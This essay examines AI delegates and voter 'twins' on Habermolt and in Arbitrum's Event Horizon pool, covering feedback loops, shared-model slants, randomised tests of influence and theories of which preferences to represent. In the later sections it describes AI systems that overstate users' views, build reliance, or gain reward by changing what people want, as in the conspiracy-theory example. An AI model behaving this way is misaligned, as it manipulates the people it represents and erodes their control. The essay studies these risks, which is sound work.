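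An interview may also change the view it is supposed to record. Low and Duys, in *Delegating Deliberation to AI Representatives* (July 2026), give the example of a proposal to ban social media for children under 15. A parent will lean towards the ban if the agent asks about children's mental health, but against it if the agent asks whether the state should decide what teenagers do online. This is an illustration, not a measurement, but it means the more varied opinions that follow interviews aren't necessarily more faithful.

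### Eight users out of 91

Of the 91 users who had submitted an opinion through an agent hosted by Habermolt, only eight (9%) had revised one. Across the website, 18% of opinions had been revised. That share may be higher because a few users revised many opinions, or because agents can also update opinions themselves on their scheduled visits.

Users may have made few revisions because they were satisfied. The 746 people in the experiment by Anthis and colleagues generally agreed that their agent had represented them accurately and had said nothing they wouldn't have said. But those agents had just interviewed them about the topic, and the researchers asked for their verdict right afterwards. Most opinions on Habermolt come from a general memory, and the users they represent may never have read them.

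Low and Duys offer a less comfortable explanation: people don't bother to check their agents when the discussion won't change anything. They found that getting people to come back was at least as hard as representing them faithfully. Even people who do check can miss mistakes, as the Swedish experiments with altered answers showed. The revision rate alone is poor evidence of approval, because it doesn't distinguish satisfied users from absent ones.

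The few corrections that users explained are more informative. Low and colleagues recorded 12 exchanges in which a user told the agent what was wrong with an opinion, about half of them after a special email had pointed out risky opinions. Nine ended with the user saving a new version. Some users toned down claims that were too strong, for instance by calling AI "supporting" rather than "essential" infrastructure. Others wanted to add a second position to the one the agent had chosen. One user couldn't understand the opinion at all and asked for simpler language.

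Agents instructed not to hedge would be expected to overstate their users' views. A user who is 60% in favour of something gets an opinion that sounds 100% in favour, much like an app that displays "you would approve" without the percentage. If users move towards what they read, such an opinion could influence them even when it takes the side they already favour.

Asking for a rewrite didn't always help. One agent had argued for a world government, and its user objected that central planning had failed in the Soviet Union. The agent conceded the point in its new draft but reached the same conclusion, so the user gave up. Two of the nine users who saved a new version had to add substantial text by hand.

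### What returns to the memory

Habermolt updates each delegate's memory instead of retraining a language model on each user's answers, so a memory update is the closest equivalent to retraining. New information enters the memory through interviews, the user's own edits and the user's corrections to opinions. If those were the only routes, an uncorrected opinion would leave the memory unchanged. The delegate wouldn't learn from its own output, but it could go out of date and keep expressing an old view in the user's name if the user changed their mind without telling anyone.

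Text written by agents could also affect what an agent records about its user. On each scheduled visit, the agent first deals with any opinions the user has rejected, then joins new deliberations, and finally saves "anything new about the human's values". If the user has rejected nothing and hasn't been in touch, the only new material is text that agents wrote. An agent that drew conclusions about its user from this text would be treating its own output, or that of other agents, as evidence about a person. Low and colleagues publish the instruction but no figures on how often agents draw such conclusions.

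The effect would be much larger if a platform treated silence as agreement. Suppose an agent's memory holds five statements from its user, and the agent writes 15 opinions, the average on Habermolt. If the user revises none of them and the platform saves them all as the user's views, the agent has written three-quarters of the record. Each update would leave 80% of any mistake uncorrected in the earlier model of a delegate that learns from its own votes, with an influence strength of 0.2. Removing 98% of the mistake would take 18 updates, compared with three if the record contained only the user's answers. The platform could still report that 83 of its 91 users had agreed with everything their agents wrote.

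The weekly email can't reveal mistakes in the agent's memory, because the model that chooses what to feature compares each opinion with that same memory. For example, a user might tell the agent that they would accept nuclear power if the government solved the waste problem, and the agent might record only that they support nuclear power. An opinion calling for ten new reactors would then fit the memory, so it would get a low risk score and the email would feature something else. This is close to a self-confirming equilibrium, since everything the platform checks agrees with the false belief.

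Low and colleagues' tests of the group statements have the same limitation. Two AI judges decided which suited each participant better, the statement that agents had proposed and ranked or a summary that a single language model had written from all the opinions. Among consistent verdicts, one judge preferred the agents' statement 62% of the time and the other 93%. But the judges had only the participants' stored profiles and the opinions their agents had written. A statement could score well by matching an agent's opinion even if that opinion misrepresented the user.

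When users did correct an opinion, the change usually reached the memory too, so later opinions could improve. Earlier opinions on similar topics didn't change, because the memory is one block of text and the website doesn't trace which part led to which opinion. Those opinions count towards the group's results until the user finds and fixes each one. Low and colleagues point out that this problem grows as the platform becomes more useful, because a busier agent leaves more old opinions behind.

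Habermolt also doesn't record why a user made a change. The agent may have been wrong, in which case its other opinions on the subject are probably wrong too. Or the user may have changed their mind, perhaps after reading the group's statement. In that case, those opinions were accurate when the agent wrote them, and the revision may be a sign of influence. Low and colleagues suggest asking users which happened.

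A log of corrections would still miss users who read a mistaken opinion their agent wrote and came to agree with it, because they would have no reason to correct it. Finding them would require knowing what users thought before their agents wrote anything. Low and colleagues didn't measure users' views before and after, so their data can't show whether Habermolt has changed anyone's mind.

### How a shared model could change a majority

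Low and Duys warn that an agent whose user never returns comes to reflect the company that built its language model, and that everyone who uses the same model then starts to sound alike. Even a small slant in the model could then matter in a vote.

In a hypothetical town of 1,000 residents, 300 firmly support a proposal and 340 firmly oppose it. The other 360 are undecided and would split evenly if they had to vote, so the proposal would fail by 480 votes to 520. Now suppose that delegates vote for everyone. They represent the residents with firm views perfectly, but they have no useful information about the undecided ones, so they follow the model's default and approve in 60% of those cases. The proposal passes by 516 votes to 484.

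Mistakes in random directions would rarely do this. If each undecided resident's delegate voted by tossing its own fair coin, the proposal would pass only about 1.5% of the time. Accuracy scores wouldn't show the difference, because the delegates would match about half of the undecided residents in both situations.

At realistic levels of influence, showing undecided residents a slanted prediction is less risky than letting delegates vote for them, because the slant changes fewer votes. Suppose an app shows all 360 undecided residents the prediction "you would approve", and they respond with an influence strength of 0.1, the rough estimate from the Swedish experiments. About 55% of them would then approve, and the proposal would fail by four votes, 498 to 502. With an influence strength of 0.2, it would pass.

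Delegates could also abstain when they don't know enough, as Habermolt's instructions require. The proposal would then fail by 300 to 340, as it would have without any delegates. But the 360 undecided residents would have no say, and they are among the people delegates are meant to bring into politics.

Using several language models might cancel out some of the slants, but it could give some voters more power than others. In 5,947 simulated discussions about dividing a budget, Anthis and colleagues found that agents running on Claude Opus 5 moved the result closer to what the people they represented wanted than agents running on four other models did. Agents also had more influence if their instructions told them to write longer messages or be less cooperative. A model's slant can matter even when people speak for themselves. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (2026)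 analyses a social network in which an AI system with a fixed bias alters the opinions people send one another. The bias affects where the group's views settle.

### Agents with real votes

Habermolt's statements don't bind anyone. Agents that cast votes with direct consequences already exist in decentralised autonomous organisations (DAOs), online groups whose members usually vote in proportion to the digital tokens they hold. Such agents are still uncommon. *Web3 x AI Agents* (2025), a survey of AI projects built on blockchains, found only ten projects that described agents taking part in governance. Some of these voting agents don't learn. On the UOMI Network, according to *DAO-enabled decentralized physical AI* (2026), agents vote for token holders by following rules set in advance. Because the rules are fixed, the agents can't drift towards their own earlier output, though the rules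 can become outdated.

Event Horizon runs voting agents for several DAOs. In September 2024, the members of Arbitrum, one of these DAOs, lent Event Horizon the voting power of 7 million tokens for a year so that people with few tokens could have more say. Only 10 to 15 people voted on each proposal during the first six months. After Event Horizon introduced agents in 2025, the number of voters rose from 10 to 150 in two weeks.

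Setting up an agent takes less than two minutes. Event Horizon's *Agentic governance* explains that the user answers some questions about their preferences and risk tolerance, and can choose from three main character types. Event Horizon's *Technical specifications* state that all the agents run on the same language model with the same weights. They differ only in a personality description and a list of things their user has asked them to remember. By default, they vote on a copy of each proposal without waiting for the user, who can see the planned vote and override it.

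The shared model hasn't made the agents unanimous. Goverland, an app for following DAO votes, lists an October 2025 ballot on council members' pay with 229 votes in favour, 123 against and 32 abstentions. Goverland's *[ARBITRUM] AGV* (2025) shows that votes in a council election that ended that December were spread over six candidates, with 39.5% for the leader. These totals may include some votes that users cast themselves, and they can't show whether the agents' disagreements matched those of their users.

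But Event Horizon casts its whole voting power for whichever option its agents prefer, so an option with 60% support among the agents gets 100% of the pool's vote in the DAO. This makes a shared slant more dangerous, because a shift of a few percentage points among the agents could switch the pool's entire vote. Event Horizon offered to abstain from contested votes that its tokens were likely to decide.

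In May 2025, L2BEAT's *[RFC] Proposal to Adjust the Voting Power of the Arbitrum Community Pool* asked Arbitrum's members to reconsider the loan. They had approved it to give more people a vote, and L2BEAT argued that they should decide separately about AI agents. One option was to cut the loan from 7 million tokens to 100,000. In the pool's own ballot, 189 votes were for this cut, 25 for keeping the full amount and three for removing it entirely.

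The group SEEDGov replied to Sinkas, who had posted the proposal for L2BEAT, and asked who controlled the pool's 187 active agents, given that barely 18 people had voted the previous December. Event Horizon had recently dealt with an incident of people using multiple identities and acknowledged it couldn't be certain that each agent belonged to a different person. The increase in voters may therefore overstate how many people gained a say in decisions.

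It is also unclear how well the agents represent their own users. Event Horizon has asked whether a DAO would rather have 10 people voting by hand or 10,000 agents that match their users' preferences 90% of the time, but the 90% is hypothetical. It also plans to refine agents by reinforcing actions that please their users. In Oberman's model, rewarding an AI for approval can encourage it to build reliance. Event Horizon's descriptions of the override feature don't include figures on how often users override their agents, which would be a useful comparison with Habermolt.

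Agreement with a DAO's decisions is a poor substitute for such figures. In *DAO-AI* (2025), a simulated agent's votes matched the final outcome about 93% of the time. Like CIP's tests on groups, that match rate doesn't show that the agent could represent any particular member. If nearly all proposals pass, an agent that approved everything would match the outcomes just as often.

Free Systems' *Training AI to Govern for Us* describes the more useful comparison, made in a small class at Stanford University. Thirty students voted on ten real shareholder proposals before they knew that their answers would be used to test an AI. They later explained their views to personal agents, which then voted on the same proposals. The agents matched the students' votes 62% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Two agents matched all ten votes. One of their students had asked for the hardest possible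 questions, and the other had told the agent to argue back.

The teachers noticed that people weren't sure what they thought on many issues, and that it sometimes felt as if the model was doing the thinking for them. One student asked his agent how it would vote on questions he hadn't answered yet. It replied that he wanted transparency and didn't want to restrict anything, which turned out to be right, although he had never stated that principle. The agent may have found a view he already held or given him a new one. His ten earlier votes could show whether he had already been voting that way, and a second vote on the same proposals could show whether the conversation had changed his mind.

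## 2022 to 2026: Telling a faithful twin from a changed voter

Like the Stanford student whose agent stated a principle for him, a voter who agrees with their twin may have held the view all along or just acquired it. Collecting more of the usual records won't reveal which is true, but withholding some predictions at random can.

### What past records can reveal

Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang (2022), in *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions*, asked when past data alone can show how predictions affect people. Most models always give the same prediction for the same information, which makes the effect hard to isolate. Suppose every young tenant in a city sees a twin's prediction that they have an 80% chance of approving rent control, and 80% of them then approve it. Perhaps 80% would have approved it anyway, or perhaps only 70% would have and the prediction persuaded the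 rest. No young tenant saw a different prediction, so the operator has nothing to compare them with. The paper proves that without further assumptions, even unlimited data of this kind can't show which explanation is right.

Under certain conditions, an operator that recorded the prediction each person saw can estimate the effect from past data. The simplest condition is some randomness in the predictions. For example, an operator might add random noise to each percentage to protect voters' privacy. Two similar tenants might then see 76% and 84%, and differences in answers across many such pairs would show how much the number shown affects the answer.

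A cut-off can also help separate accurate prediction from influence. If an app displays "you would approve" above 50% and "you would reject" below it, voters with predictions of 49% and 51% are nearly identical but see opposite messages. A jump in approval between them is evidence of influence. But the jump may be weak evidence about voters far from the cut-off, who probably have firmer views.

The effect can also show up if the twin is more complicated than the opinions it predicts. Suppose support for a policy rises steadily with age, but the twin wrongly predicts a dip around age 40. If 40-year-olds' answers then dip too, the twin probably caused the dip. This inference depends on unaided support rising steadily with age, which the operator can't check using answers the twin has already influenced.

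Mendler-Dünner and colleagues tried this in simulations based on US census data. They trained a model to predict outcomes from people's characteristics and the predictions those people had received. When one of the conditions held, the model correctly predicted the effect of a new predictor. When none held, using the earlier predictions as an input made its results worse.

None of these methods necessarily shows what voters would say if they saw no prediction. As an earlier example showed, two voters with unaided approval rates of 70% and 75% can respond identically to every number they are shown. The operator can tell them apart only by asking them something without showing a number.

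Watching for changes over time also isn't enough to tell a faithful twin from a changed voter. In *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future*, Gower-Winter, Krempl and colleagues (2024) point out that standard tools for detecting changes in data can't distinguish changes the model caused from other changes. For example, voters may start to favour library spending because of their twins, or because a popular library is about to close.

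### A randomised test

The operator can measure the twin's influence directly by randomizing when voters see its predictions. For each question, the operator stores the twin's prediction and randomly assigns the voter to see it either before or after answering. The operator then compares how often each group's answers match the stored predictions. Because assignment is random, the groups are alike on average in everything else, including the news they have read. If the difference is too large to be chance, seeing the prediction before answering must have caused it.

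The comparison should measure voters' agreement with their twins rather than their approval of the proposals, because twins can influence supporters and opponents in opposite directions without changing overall approval.

Comparing different people or different questions is also better than asking one person the same question twice. A person who has just given an answer may repeat it to appear consistent, which would hide the twin's influence.

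The number of answers needed depends mainly on the size of the shift. If p is the rate of agreement without the prediction and q is the rate with it, a standard approximation is

answers per group = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)] / (q − p)².

The 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives the test an 80% chance of detecting a real shift (80% power). For a shift from 70% to 75%, the formula gives 7.84 × 0.3975 / 0.0025, or about 1,250 answers in each group. The last column of the table shows how long one voter answering 20 questions a month would take to supply both groups.

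| Agreement without seeing the prediction | Agreement after seeing it | Answers needed per group | Time for one voter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 80% | 290 | 2.4 years |
| 70% | 75% | 1,250 | 10 years |
| 70% | 74% | 2,000 | 16 years |
| 70% | 72% | 8,100 | 67 years |
| 70% | 71% | 33,000 | 270 years |

An operator can therefore measure influence across a population, but rarely in a single voter. Detecting the five-point shift takes 2,500 answers, which 125 voters could provide by answering 20 questions each. Habermolt had collected 2,404 opinions by May 2026, so a platform of that size could almost run the test if its users answered the questions themselves. At an influence strength of 0.1, the rough estimate from the Swedish experiments, the example voter would shift by only two points, and detecting that would take about 810 voters.

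Gower-Winter and Krempl (2026), in *Actions Have Consequences*, derive a formula by which only 613 answers per group are needed to detect the five-point shift. With that many, the expected difference barely reaches statistical significance, so the test would miss a real shift of that size about half the time. They call ranges of effects too small to detect with the available data "regions of indistinguishability", and a negative result in such a region isn't evidence that a twin is harmless.

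They also tried their method on real records from a Japanese fashion website, which had randomly placed some recommended items on the left, centre or right of the page. They detected an effect of position on clicks in the men's data but not in the women's. The effect in the men's data was so small, and clicks were so rare, that the test detected it in only 52% of samples of 100,000.

A random draw for each question uses the data efficiently, because every voter contributes to both groups. But it measures only the immediate effect of each prediction. A voter who sees the twin's prediction about libraries today may still have it in mind next week, when the operator asks about buses without showing a prediction. To measure effects that build up, the operator has to show some voters no predictions for months.

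That requires more people, because one person's answers tend to resemble each other. If each voter answers 20 questions and the correlation between results from the same voter is 0.1, the operator needs about 2.9 times as many answers. To detect the five-point shift, it would need about 180 voters in each group. The longer test may still be worthwhile. In simulations by Gower-Winter and colleagues, keeping the same assigned predictions in place for longer made weak feedback easier to detect, because the effect had time to grow. Depending on the settings, their method also raised a false alarm in up to 20% of runs without feedback.

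### Showing voters random predictions

The method in *Actions Have Consequences* assigns each person a random prediction instead of hiding predictions. It does this before any model is in use, then checks whether the outcomes differ. For a twin, this would mean telling some voters at random that they are certain to approve a proposal and others that they are certain to reject it.

In such a test, with an influence strength of 0.2, the example voter would approve 80% of expansions after the first message and 60% after the second. About 80 answers per group would be enough to detect that difference, compared with 2,000 for the four-point effect of the twin's real prediction.

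But the operator would be misinforming voters about their own opinions, and some of the effect might last. The Swedish researchers did this with volunteers and told them the truth afterwards. A platform that did it during a real vote could change the result, so hiding predictions is the better method for a twin already in public use.

Either test can miss influence if some voters move towards their twins and others move away. Gower-Winter and Krempl acknowledge that their test can therefore detect influence but can't rule it out. An operator could analyse groups of voters separately, such as those who trust the app and those who don't, but each group would need a full-sized sample.

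Influence also complicates the use of twins to estimate public opinion. A method called prediction-powered inference combines many model predictions with a smaller number of real answers to narrow the margin of error. *Statistical Inference under Performativity* (2026) extends it to cases where the predictions influence the answers, and shows how to calculate valid confidence intervals. The intervals show how precise an estimate is, but the operator still has to decide whether to estimate what voters say when they have twins or what they would say without them.

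### How far an operator could move its voters

The randomised test measures the current twin's influence. Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner proposed a broader measure in *Performative Power*. They define performative power as the largest average change in people's behaviour that a firm could cause through any action available to it.

For example, suppose half the users of a twin resemble the example voter and approve 74% of expansions while seeing its predictions, and the other half approve 26%. Without the predictions, the rates would be 70% and 30%, so withdrawing the twin would move each user by four points. If the app told everybody they were certain to approve, the rates would become 80% and 40%, an average change of 10 points from 74% and 26%. If it told each person the opposite of what they tended to think, everybody would move by 14 points. The operator's performative power is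 therefore at least 14 points, even if it only shows honest predictions.

In the example, personalisation also increases the average shift in people's views from 10 points, with one message for everybody, to 14, with a separate message for each person. Hardt and colleagues likewise find that a monopoly in their market model has the most power when it can personalise its decisions.

Because performative power is a maximum, testing any single action gives a lower bound on it. The test doesn't require knowing the operator's intentions or how its model works. Under suitable conditions, performative power also limits how much accuracy an operator could gain by steering, that is, by taking its influence into account. The gain is at most the operator's performative power multiplied by a constant that depends on how it measures error. A regulator who could show that this power was low would have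 little reason to worry about steering.

Outsiders can measure a platform's influence on its users without the firm's cooperation. Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt (2024), in *An engine not a camera*, built a browser extension that randomly rearranged search results on participants' screens. They collected about 57,000 searches from more than 80 people over five months. Moving Google's top result down one place reduced clicks on it by 42%, and moving it down two places reduced them by more than half. Researchers could build a similar extension to hide a twin's predictions on random questions, if voters agreed to install it and the twin ran in a browser. The volunteers might not be typical users, though, and clicks are easier to change than opinions.

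Competition can reduce performative power. In the model used in *Performative Power*, two firms offering perfect substitutes are enough to reduce it to zero, because users can switch freely. This supports Hidalgo's proposal that voters choose their prediction algorithm from an open market. But a twin that has learned from years of a voter's answers is hard to replace unless the voter can transfer those data to another one. Competing twins that run on the same language model may also push voters in the same direction.

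### What the safeguards guarantee and cost

An operator can protect its training data by retraining only on unaided answers. *Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating* (Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues, 2022) studies a similar method for medical risk scores, using the example of a score for pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy. Doctors give aspirin to women with high scores, which prevents some cases. If researchers then retrain the score on all the women, the old warning signs look less dangerous than they are, and the new score may fail to flag women who need treatment.

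Their solution is a holdout set, a random group of patients whose doctors don't see the score. The researchers retrain only on this group, so the new score estimates what a patient's risk would be if the doctor didn't see a score. The holdout patients are worse off because their treatment is less well targeted. Under simplifying assumptions, the total harm grows more slowly than the population, so a population 1,000 times larger has only about 100 times as much. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues argue that refusing to hold anyone out can be less ethical, because everybody then gets a worse score.

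They also warn that researchers have to choose the holdout group in advance. Patients whose doctors saw the score but didn't act on it can't serve as that group. Similarly, a voter who reads the twin's view and rejects it hasn't given an unaided answer.

Holdout sets are harder to use for voter twins than for risk scores, because a twin describes one person rather than a population. Other people's unaided answers can improve the shared language model, but they can't show what is distinctive about a particular voter, so the operator needs unaided answers from every voter. If a voter answers 20 questions a month and the operator hides its prediction for a tenth of them, it collects 24 unaided answers a year. An estimate of the voter's approval rate based on those answers would typically be off by about nine percentage points through chance alone. Hiding half the predictions would reduce this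 error to about four points, but the voter would get less help.

Retraining on unaided answers keeps the twin faithful but doesn't stop it from influencing the voter. The example voter would still approve 74% of expansions after seeing a prediction of 70%. The twin would also look slightly less accurate in use than one trained on all the answers, with a squared error of 0.194 instead of 0.1875, so an operator that chose models by their accuracy in use would reject the faithful twin. Retraining on unaided answers is more useful for a delegate whose voter never sees its predictions, because the delegate's votes would follow the voter's unaided views.

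Hiding each prediction until the voter has answered would ensure that it didn't influence that answer. The twin could still help afterwards, for instance by flagging an answer that seems inconsistent with something the voter said before. But the voter would have to answer every question, which is the work the twin was meant to save. Hiding predictions on a random sample of questions is a reasonable compromise, and the answers to those questions can be used for both retraining and the randomised test. Even these answers may reflect predictions the voter saw earlier, so the operator should also hide all predictions from some voters for longer periods.

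A third safeguard is to record corrections separately from changes of mind. When a voter edits an opinion, the app could ask them to click one of two buttons, "this was never my view" or "I have changed my mind". After a correction, the operator should check the twin's earlier opinions on similar questions. After a change of mind, those opinions can stay as a record of the voter's past views, and only future ones need to change.

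But this works only if voters know which button to press. In the Swedish experiments, many people defended altered answers as their own, so they would have seen nothing to correct. The buttons also collect nothing from voters who never check their twins, and on Habermolt only 9% of users had revised an opinion. A log of corrections can help an operator fix mistakes that voters notice, but it can't measure how much the twins influence voters.

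Slower retraining gives the operator time to test each version. With 200 voters who each answer 20 questions a month, the operator would need about four months of data to detect a two-point shift. If it retrained every month, the results would mix the effects of several versions. But slower retraining doesn't change where the example twin eventually settles, and a voter who changed their mind between versions would be represented by an outdated twin. Memory resets and caps on reliance limit how much a voter depends on the twin, but they don't show what the voter would think without it.

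### When an AI can change what people want

These safeguards mostly aim to protect the unaided answer, but a changed answer isn't always worse. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, ask which of a person's preferences an AI should serve if it can influence them. In one of their examples, Alice asks her assistant to refuse any future requests for unhealthy food, and later asks it to ignore that instruction and order some, so the assistant can't satisfy both her earlier and later preferences.

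An AI rewarded for giving a person whatever they want at each moment can score higher by changing what they want. In another example, Bob doesn't want to see conspiracy theories, but would want them if he came to believe them. The AI loses 100 points the first time it shows them to him, because he dislikes them, and gains 100 points each time after that. Over three rounds, it gains a total of 100 points if it turns Bob into a conspiracy theorist and none if it leaves him alone.

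Asking voters whether they are happy with their twins can't settle whether the twins are faithful, because a voter whom the twin has persuaded will sincerely report that it represents them well. Retraining may not help, since a voter whose preferences have changed may ask for a twin that acts the same way.

Carroll and colleagues compare eight rules for deciding which preferences count and find that each either risks unwanted influence or makes the AI too cautious to be useful. Several of these rules match positions in the dispute over what a voter's twin should represent.

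### The unaided answer or the considered one

One position is that a twin should serve the preferences its voter would have had without it. Carroll and colleagues describe these as the person's preferences under "natural" evolution. They can change as the voter reads, argues and grows older, so this standard doesn't hold anyone to the opinions they had when they signed up. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues apply the same standard to medical risk. Holding out some voters at random provides a direct way to estimate what their preferences would be without a twin.

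The main objection to serving a voter's unaided answer is that it gives up any improvement the AI could bring about. A voter might oppose a bus plan because they wrongly believe it would close their local stop. If the twin corrects the mistake and the voter then supports the plan, serving the unaided answer would mean voting against a plan the voter now supports. Parties, newspapers and friends also influence voters, sometimes with false claims, so the world without the twin isn't neutral either.

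Others would have the twin act on the answer its voter would give after reflection. In 2004, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed a version of this called "coherent extrapolated volition", in which an AI would act on what people would want if they knew more and had thought more carefully. On the bus plan, the twin would support what the voter would choose if they understood the route.

This works well for simple factual mistakes. It is much harder to predict what somebody would conclude about immigration or taxes after long reflection, and nobody can easily check the prediction. Carroll and colleagues object that whoever picks the "correct" preferences is making a moral choice on the person's behalf. In the study by Fulay and colleagues, models that judged what would be best for simulated voters in the long run gave answers much closer to the models' own defaults. A twin designed to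 serve reflective preferences could therefore replace voters' views with the model's.

### Any answer that a fair process produces

Deliberative democrats care more about how people reach an opinion than about whether it matches what they thought before. The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas holds that political decisions are legitimate if the people they affect could agree to them in free and open discussion, where better arguments prevail over power. The American political scientist James Fishkin turned a similar idea into an experiment called deliberative polling. Organisers survey a random sample of citizens, give them balanced information, let them question experts and discuss the issue in moderated groups, and then survey them again.

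Fishkin expects opinions to change, and considers the later opinions better evidence of what an informed public would want. On this view, a shift from 70% to 75% approval doesn't show that a twin had an improper influence. It matters whether voters changed their minds for reasons they had a fair chance to examine.

A bare prediction does poorly by this standard, because "you would approve this" isn't a reason to approve it. A twin that set out the best arguments on both sides would do better. An operator could test whether the prediction influences voters apart from the arguments by giving all voters the same arguments but showing only some of them the prediction.

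Delegates raise another difficulty. Low and colleagues built Habermolt to extend deliberation to people who don't have time for it, and cite Habermas and Fishkin as background. But when agents exchange arguments while their users are away, the users don't hear those arguments or get to answer them. Deliberation can legitimise a change in a voter's opinion only if the voter takes part, at least by reading the arguments and deciding whether they are convincing.

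### Preferences that form when somebody asks

People may have no unaided answer to protect. The American political scientist Philip Converse argued in 1964 that many people have no real opinion on most policy questions. His evidence was that their answers changed almost at random when interviewers asked them again. In 1992 John Zaller, another American political scientist, argued that people usually answer survey questions from whatever considerations come to mind at that moment. That would explain why a parent's view of a social media ban could depend on what an interviewer asked first.

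If this is right, hiding the twin's prediction gives the voter one fewer consideration to draw on, rather than revealing a truer opinion. The randomised test still works, because it compares how people answer under two conditions, and both answers are real. But a difference shows only that the prediction affects people's answers, not which answer is the voter's own.

The argument is strongest for unfamiliar questions and much weaker for firmly held views. An operator could tell the two apart by asking a voter the same question in several fair wordings, without showing a prediction. Consistent answers give the twin a definite view to represent. If the answer changes with the wording, a delegate has little basis for voting either way and should abstain or ask the voter to think about the issue.

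Carroll and colleagues suggest that an AI should act only in ways that every version of the person it could bring about would consider at least as good as having no AI. This cautious rule doesn't require anyone to decide which preferences are authentic. A twin that reminds people of an upcoming vote would probably pass, but a delegate that casts a vote only the changed voter would support would fail. The drawback is that doing nothing may be the only option that passes when the possible versions of a person disagree strongly.

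### Citizens who learn by taking part

Some critics reject the whole search for the right preferences to represent. Cosmos Institute's *Politics Cannot be Simulated* distinguishes two purposes of civic life, collecting people's preferences and forming citizens. It cites the Augmented Democracy project, which grew out of Hidalgo's proposal, as an example of AI that serves only the first purpose.

The argument goes back to Aristotle, who thought that people become just by doing just things. Citizens in ancient Athens learned to govern by attending the assembly, judging court cases and holding office. The French writer Alexis de Tocqueville made a similar case for juries in the 1830s. Professional judges might reach better verdicts more quickly, but serving on a jury taught people to take responsibility for their decisions. John Stuart Mill thought that public duties made people weigh interests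 other than their own.

On this view, a perfectly accurate twin would still be a poor substitute for taking part. Even if it cast the same vote its owner would have cast, the owner wouldn't have listened to opponents, compromised or lived with responsibility for the result. Better accuracy might even make matters worse by giving people less reason to get involved. Cosmos Institute argues that no AI system, however carefully designed, can provide the experience of taking part.

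Supporters of twins can reply that few citizens get this experience now. Cosmos Institute itself describes modern politics as "a system for making decisions rather than citizens", and acknowledges that only about a tenth of the people living under Athenian rule had political rights. Somebody with two jobs and no time for meetings doesn't lose much civic education by letting a twin estimate their view of a transport bill. The objection is stronger when twins would replace juries, local meetings and other activities in which people still decide things together.

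Cosmos Institute accepts that more modest AI tools could make it easier for citizens to take part, for example by explaining a planning document to the residents it affects or helping people with a shared concern to meet. A twin could also help by identifying the few decisions its voter would most want to make personally.

Researchers could test part of the disagreement by offering twins to a random half of a group of volunteers. After a year or two, they could compare how much the two halves knew about local issues, how often they attended meetings and whether they voted. If the people with twins took part less, the critics would have good evidence that delegation weakens citizenship. If they took part more, the critics could still argue that a vote cast by a model isn't self-government, however accurate the twin was.
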